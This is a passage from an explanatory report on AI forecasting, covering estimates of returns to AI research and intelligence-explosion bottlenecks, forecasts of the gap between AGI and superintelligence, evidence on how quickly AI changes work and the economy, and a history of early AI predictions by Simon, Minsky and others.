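The equation also doesn't give the number of doublings between AGI and superintelligence. It treats a better AI as equivalent to more workers, but more workers can't always replace better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, by this reasoning, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

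### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers divide the growth rate of AI software by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

Two other estimates come from papers Tom Davidson co-wrote at the research organisation Forethought: *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Epoch AI's estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Tadepalli compares all of these, along with an estimate from computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The ranges are of different statistical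 kinds.

| Estimate | Based on | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

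Most central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include both explosion and slowdown. The inputs are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort on language models by the number of published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's work complained that half the inputs to one of their estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 pools several measures of efficiency. The measure that best fits his model, the decline in computing needed to answer graduate-level science questions, gives 1.17, which would raise *r* to about 1.36. He kept the pooled figure because that measure is based on a few models over a short period.

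Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep them from holding back everything else. He estimates this speed from METR's task horizon and gets a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. As before, anything above 1 is enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments or training.

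### Could something else hold progress back?

Diminishing returns are already part of *r*. The main dispute is about bottlenecks that the simple equation omits.

**Computing power for experiments.** AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers are of limited use if they share the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing. They examined how the mix of chips and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

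One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing, and if it is below 1, it can't. The estimate was 2.58 when the study counted raw computing power, but about zero when it counted experiments near the size of the largest current models. The second estimate implies that more researchers without more experiments would achieve almost nothing. The results differ because computing became cheaper while the largest models grew, which made each full-sized experiment more expensive.

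These data can't show which of the two is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If that ratio changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The answer depends on whether small experiments reliably show what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and automated researchers might get better at it.

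Even a milder bottleneck could prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where labour can partly replace computing, but computing accounts for about two-thirds of their combined contribution to research. That cuts *r* to a third of its value and puts all their central estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues use the figures without this correction when they calculate that, with no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They treat computing as a separate question on which the evidence is mixed, so their calculation is best read as what could happen if computing turns out not to matter much.

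They also argue that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, so having far more should speed it up. But adding researchers may not help as much as removing them would hurt. A kitchen with ten ovens gets less done if it goes from ten cooks to one, but if it went to a hundred, they would still have only ten ovens to share.

**Training runs take time.** A large training run can last three months or more, so only about four can be done in a row each year. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made both training and experiments more efficient, so developers could keep shortening them. But the wait stays the same if developers use the gains to train larger models instead. Developers could also keep improving one model after its main training run, but nobody knows how far that can go.

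A shortage of training data could slow the move from AGI to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace of AI progress after 2028, and people may be unable to write useful examples for an AI that surpasses them. In mathematics and coding, models avoid the problem by practising on tasks that a computer can check. AI research partly suits this method, because an agent can change a program and measure the result. Biology suits it less well, because experiments have to wait for cells to grow. An explosion in AI research could therefore produce systems far better than people at software but not at medicine.

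If some essential part of AI research resisted automation, people would still have to do it, and their speed would limit progress. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research overcomes this limit, provided the automation advances fast enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

Ho and Whitfill think there is little more to learn from existing data and that experiments would be more informative. They suggest, for example, randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes and seeing how much progress each group makes.

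### Forecasts of the gap

Forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence use different start and end points, so they can't be compared directly. Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents about this gap in 2012 and 2013, and the online essay *The Intelligence Explosion* quotes the answers. In 2022, AI Impacts asked about progress after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier forecast by Davidson. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes company leader Elon Musk.

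| Forecaster and date | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | AI as good as a typical person in most professions | AI that greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, 2022 | HLMI | AI vastly better than people in all professions | 60% within 30 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all human jobs | Significantly superhuman AI | Within a year |
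| Musk, late 2024 | AI smarter than any one person, by the end of 2025 | AI smarter than all people combined, by 2030 | About five years |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |

Lifland defines superintelligence much as *AI 2027* did. His starting point comes before AGI, so he expects a shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence than the table shows. The survey results are consistent with a much longer gap. Most respondents were not specialists in this question, but the specialists had no past takeoff to learn from either.

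Musk's first date passed without an AI that was generally better than every person. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That level falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, so his forecast doesn't include an estimate of the time between them.

Lifland's odds are higher than those from the AI Futures Project's own model, which were 26% within one year and 43% within three. He raised them partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. In the model's median case, improvements in AI's research judgment do not produce an explosion by themselves, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last, much as at *r* = 0.8 in the simple equation. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter. Even without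 an explosion, the model can still reach superintelligence because companies keep adding chips. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on the date of automated coding.

By November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. One of their methods, a simple model by Davidson, puts superintelligence about a year later if software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. That estimate therefore depends on the unresolved dispute over *r* and computing power.

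Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. The sample is small, and ten participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

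### Why this stage is harder to forecast than AGI

People show that human-level general intelligence is possible, and they provide a standard for measuring how close AI has come to it. Superintelligence has no comparable example or standard. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting already lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which are needed to judge forecasters' accuracy, and they want outsiders to test takeoff models as rigorously as climate models are tested. Forecasts of takeoff can't be checked against the outcome until takeoff has happened.

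Most tests also stop at or near the human level. METR measures a task's length by how long an expert takes to finish it, so it cannot assign a length to a task that no expert can finish. A test that defines 100% as the ability of a well-educated person cannot distinguish an AI slightly above that level from one far above it. Outsiders may not get to run tests at all. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve AI with advanced research abilities for internal use.

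The date of superintelligence also inherits the uncertainty about AGI. If *T* is the date of AGI and *G* is the gap, then

variance of (*T* + *G*) = variance of *T* + variance of *G* + 2 × covariance of *T* and *G*

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 years for the time until AGI and 5 years for the gap between AGI and superintelligence. If the two are unrelated, the standard deviation for the arrival of superintelligence is about 11 years. If earlier AGI tends to come with a shorter gap, with a correlation of 0.5, it is about 13 years. The AI Futures Model assumes a link in this direction, because the same strong feedback that brings AGI sooner also shortens the gap. Kokotajlo is unsure that this is right, because if AGI comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

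The time from AGI to superintelligence also depends on how AGI is defined. A less demanding definition puts AGI earlier and leaves a longer gap before superintelligence. Shane Legg's forecast of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 could therefore be followed by a long gap, whereas an AI that beats the best experts in every field would have little further to go.

### Is mathematics a partial example?

In mathematics, AI has already gone from below the level of skilled people to results that no person had achieved. This took about three years, from the ratings by Morris and colleagues in September 2023 to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September 2026. The Olympiad gold medal came only 14 months before that announcement, although a gold medallist is still far from being a leading mathematician.

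This is good evidence that training on human work does not limit AI to the human level. It also shows how to test an AI beyond that level in at least one field, by giving it problems no one has solved and using a computer to check formal proofs of the answers.

However, the same ease of checking helped developers train AI in mathematics, so AI may progress differently in fields where answers are harder to check. Solving problems also does not show that AI surpasses mathematicians at choosing questions or developing theories.

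Mathematics is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because between 2023 and 2026 human researchers still directed the work and companies added enormous amounts of computing power. We therefore can't infer from it how fast AI would have improved by itself on a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues think AI could be superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. In that case, AI would pass the best humans in one field after another, and the date of superintelligence would depend on when it did so in the last field that the definition includes.

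## How long does a new capability take to change work and the economy?

AI could outperform the best humans in one field after another while most people keep working much as before. Its effect on their work depends on who buys it, what the law allows and how firms reorganise around it, all of which may change more slowly than computing power or algorithms. A forecast of AI's impact therefore needs a separate estimate of how long a new capability takes to be deployed and then to transform work and the economy.

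### Electrification

The usual historical example is electricity, which the economic historian Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. In History News Network's summary of his argument, electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to David's paper, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899. Their share took about two more decades to reach half, and the large productivity gains came in the early 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

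The delay came mainly from factory design. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts and belts that drove every machine, so owners built multi-storey factories around it. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had little reason to replace it.

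David (2000) argued in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that any technology with a wide range of uses needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits, which typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place. He wrote that enthusiasts commonly see the distant future clearly but miss the obstacles immediately ahead, an error he called "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness.

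David and Wright argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that electrification was not the only cause of the 1920s boom. Labour had also become more expensive after mass immigration to the United States ended, which gave factory owners another reason to reorganise. The 40-year delay partly reflects the conditions of the time, so adding 40 years to every AI forecast would be a mistake.

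### AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades. Their argument for the slow pace runs roughly as follows:

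1. AI changes the economy when people use it in production, not when a laboratory improves a model.
2. Between the two, developers must turn new methods into useful products, and people and firms must adopt the products and reorganise their work.
3. The speed of adoption and reorganisation depends mostly on people and institutions, so better models do little to increase it.
4. Economic transformation will therefore be slow even if AI capabilities improve quickly.

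Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital system. Results like this give hospitals good reason to test a new tool on their own patients before relying on it.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could help a firm adopt it by writing the software that connects it to the firm's records, training the staff and preparing the paperwork for regulators. If it could use a computer as an employee does, the firm might hardly need to reorganise. New companies could also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, accepts that impacts may be gradual at first but denies that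 this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI changes work and the economy. They attribute the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck by itself, to many heads of AI companies. But in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts to improve itself. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

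Because of this exception, the two sides disagree about less than they first seem to. Both can accept that a tool which needs constant supervision will spread slowly. They disagree about how quickly an AI would spread if it could do nearly all of a job, which no earlier technology could do. The reply is most convincing for work done entirely on a computer. It is weaker for work that depends on other people's permission or on slow physical processes. For example, an AI can draft an application to a regulator overnight, but it still has to wait for the regulator's decision.

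### Radiology

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, have been a test case for how quickly AI changes work since 2016. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

AI soon became good at reading some kinds of scan. In 2017 a Stanford system called CheXNet slightly outscored the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. A randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden later tested AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan, but in the AI group the software assigned the riskier scans to two readers and the rest to one. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers than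 standard screening, with 44% less reading work.

Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, but demand for radiologists had still grown. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. *The New York Times* reported in the same year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

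Reading scans is only part of the job. In a 2012 study at three hospitals that Mousa cites, it took up 36% of radiologists' time, and much of the rest went on talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. If AI made a share *s* of a job *k* times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With reading scans taking up 36% of a radiologist's time (*s* = 0.36), even instant reading would let a radiologist handle only about 1.6 times as many patients. If quicker, cheaper scans led doctors to order 60% more of them, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. Most AI tools also look for only a few conditions, and regulators and insurers usually want a doctor to take responsibility for the result.

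Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast of what AI could do was partly right, but his advice to stop training radiologists did not follow from it. If medical schools had followed that advice, the shortage of radiologists would now be worse.

Radiology is weaker evidence about AGI than people often suggest, because the software has never been able to do the whole job. The case combines slow adoption with incomplete ability, so it does not show how long hospitals would keep hiring radiologists if an AI could do everything a radiologist does.

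### Trials with software developers

Programming should be one of the quickest jobs for AI to change, because programmers can install a new tool in minutes and usually don't need permission. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run in early 2025, of whether AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had predicted it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%.

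METR started a larger trial with newer tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of them, in the later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
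| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include no effect, but the trial probably understates the speedup. Some developers held back tasks, others refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Becker and colleagues think developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but consider their data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

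METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoided this problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, but it suggests that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to current tools.

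In METR's original trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down by 19%. Their error is likely to matter for longer than the 19% figure, because many estimates of AI's effect on work come from asking people how much time they save. Such answers can also change for reasons that have little to do with the tools. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, although AI tools did not get worse. Developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take, or may now spend some of the saved time correcting AI's output.

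### Faster code, but not more finished software

A worker can speed up without the firm producing more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026, to compare firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that had not yet done so. This method assumes that the firms would have developed in similar ways without the tools, but it does not depend on anyone's memory.

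Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and they can rule out an increase of more than 12%. Work piled up at the review stage, where reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. They also found no significant effect on jobs. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% among engineers.

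These firms were like the factory owners who bought an electric motor and kept the old belts. Agents wrote code faster, but people still reviewed it the old way. The delay could be much shorter than it was for factories, however, because a firm can change how it reviews code without building a new plant, and AI may learn to do the reviewing. The data also end before the more capable agents of mid-2026.

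### The wider economy so far

AI has spread faster than forecasters on the LEAP panel expected, but from a low level. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. He forecasts 12% for 2027. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

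Arithmetic shows why national statistics have barely changed. If AI saved a quarter of the time on 5.7% of tasks, it would save about 1.4% of all working time, spread over several years. Firms would also have to put that time to productive use before the statistics showed a gain.

AI has already raised US GDP slightly, but mostly through spending on AI rather than its use. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that imports made up three-quarters of the extra spending, and imports do not add to GDP, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect was about 0.6% when it included the consumer spending encouraged by the accompanying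 rise in share prices.

Neither figure includes any gain in productivity from using AI. Furman sees possible signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". Measured labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026. But a measure that allows for how hard firms are working their existing staff and equipment grew by only 0.07%, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Carollo and colleagues say the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

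Evidence on jobs is also mixed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no strong link to whether the employer had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

### What economists expect from rapid progress

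In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how the economy would develop under three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. Robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents could assume that adoption would lag behind these capabilities.

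| | Expected overall | In the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual US growth | 2.5% | About 4% (economists alone: 3.5%) |
| Share of adults in the labour force | Small decline | From 62% now to 55% by 2050 |

AI would account for about half of the fall in the labour force, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. At 4% annual growth, an economy becomes 2.2 times as large in 20 years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5%. This is a big difference, but 4% is far below the 19% a year in Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff.

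On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario, so they were not simply dismissing AI progress. Experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. An expert's overall growth forecast is an average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is. Suppose two experts expect 4% growth in the rapid scenario and 2% otherwise, but one gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%. A third expert who agrees with the first, except in expecting 10% growth in the rapid scenario, has an overall forecast of 3.6%.

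More evidence about AI capabilities would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved. Economists justify their modest figures partly by how earlier technologies spread, but none of those technologies could do most human work, so history may be a poor guide to the rapid scenario. In models where AI automates both production and research, growth can keep accelerating. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He based this on limited adoption and on the tasks AI could then do, so his estimate and the models of accelerating growth largely describe different kinds of AI.

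### Medium-term lists

Many medium-term forecasts combine a prediction about what AI will be able to do with a prediction about how widely it will be used. The table separates the two for some of the earlier examples.

| Item | Ability in late 2026 | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless transport | Works in some cities | Companies build fleets and map new areas; authorities allow them |
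| Medical diagnosis | Matches doctors on some scans | Regulators approve it; hospitals reorganise; someone accepts liability |
| Household robots | Not yet reliable | Makers cut prices; owners trust robots near children |
| Automated AI research | Does much of the work, under human direction | Very little, because the developer is also the user |

Driverless taxis and AI that reads medical scans already exist, so they are near-term by Baum's definition, but their main effects on cities and hospitals could be decades away. Household robots aren't capable enough yet, and adoption will take more time once they are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe their subject as the "medium-term future of AI", but they expect this period to last for decades, well into what the World Economic Forum calls the long term.

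Automated AI research has the shortest delay because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is good enough, without persuading a customer or a regulator. AI could therefore speed up Anthropic's research considerably in a year when its effect on national productivity was hard to detect. If that research leads to AI that improves itself, the discontinuity that Narayanan names as the exception to his argument could come before most firms have finished adopting the AI of 2026.

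## How did predictions made ten years or more ahead turn out?

People have been predicting human-level AI for almost 70 years, so many forecasts made ten or more years ahead can now be checked. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, made the best-known early ones and were far too optimistic. Sixty years after Simon's first predictions, machine learning researchers expected AI to progress much more slowly in mathematics than it did.

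### Herbert Simon's four predictions

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

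| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer "will be the world's chess champion" | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1996 at the earliest, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra; certainly by 2026 |
| A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | No agreed date, since it depends on the critics |
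| "Most theories in psychology" will be computer programs or statements about them | Not by 1967; psychologists widely accepted computer models only after the late 1970s |

Simon was confident because he had seen working programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his examples. One program learned to tell two letters apart, one designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and one composed music in the style of Palestrina. Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find proofs of mathematical theorems. Simon thought people solved loosely defined problems in the same way, so he expected computers to take on those problems too. But he warned that successful examples were "still very few".

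The chess forecast rested on especially thin evidence. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess programmer who had read about the program behind the forecast and remembered laughing, "because I knew too much about chess".

Simon's prediction about psychology failed partly because psychologists had little access to computers. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, describe a Harvard research centre whose computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week in the mid-1960s, with 56 of those hours spent on debugging and maintenance. By 1969 the centre still had not used it to simulate thinking. Psychologists came to accept Simon's view once they had personal computers in their laboratories.

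A philosopher asked Simon about the chess forecast in a 1998 email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right that a computer would become the best chess player, but his date was 30 years too early.

### "Any work that a man can do"

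Simon also predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this to his 1965 book, *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960.

Simon's forecast was wrong, but in context it is less extreme than it sounds. He was describing what machines would be technically able to do, and he expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, including some manual work, driving earth-moving equipment and face-to-face services. HLMI would be cheaper than people at every task, so he was probably not predicting HLMI.

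The economist Richard Langlois thinks this part of the essay has aged very well. His 2002 paper, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's list of people's greatest remaining advantages: a brain that can solve many kinds of problem, flexible senses and hands, and legs that carry them over rough ground. Simon was largely right about which work would be hardest to automate, although he was badly wrong about the date. In 2026 hands and legs are still hard to replace, though the brain's advantage is shrinking.

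### The quotation attributed to Minsky

Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". That generation ended in the 1990s, and neither prediction had come true when Minsky died in 2016.

A much bolder forecast is quoted more often, but Minsky may not have made it. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky predicted a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then teach itself and reach genius level within months. Darrach also reported that other researchers found this timetable too hopeful and that many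 of them suggested 15 years.

Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied it at the time, wrote a long rebuttal and later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, said Darrach had invented some quotations and described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

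The evidence that Minsky was more cautious in 1970 is weak too. He later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years to build, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981. The 1967 statement is a safer example of his optimism, because he certainly wrote it.

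### From optimism to caution

Muehlhauser finds that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Many also expected to learn within a few years how people think.

Forecasters moved their dates later as the work proved harder. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would happen in 1978. In 1970 he predicted an ultraintelligent machine for about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

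Some scientists had been cautious from the start. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Sceptics may have had less reason to publish a date, so the forecasts that survive could make the field look more optimistic than it was.

A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when AI would reach the level of an adult human. Among those who gave a date, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The first group was wrong by 1992 and, on most definitions, the second was wrong by 2022, so those who expected it later have done best.

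By the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to avoid such forecasts. One search of the literature found only three published by individuals between 1971 and 1992. In the 2006 conference poll that Müller and Bostrom report, 82% of respondents chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Many recent forecasts imply these answers were too pessimistic.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this claim against 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had gathered by searching the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

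Of the 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of past failed predictions. They had expected experts to do badly because people learn good judgment through quick feedback, which AGI forecasters don't get.

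A set of 55 predictions did not support the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were therefore each counted as both expert and non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the count using each person's profession.

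| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are very small, but they no longer look alike. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but the tendency is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among people who specialise in AGI.

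AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a further clean-up that removed duplicates, survey results and statements not about general AI, leaving 65 predictions. The median prediction put AI 30 years away, and all six predictions from before 1980 put it closer than that. The chance of this happening by luck is about 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so the early optimism was probably real. People who volunteered a public prediction gave dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews.

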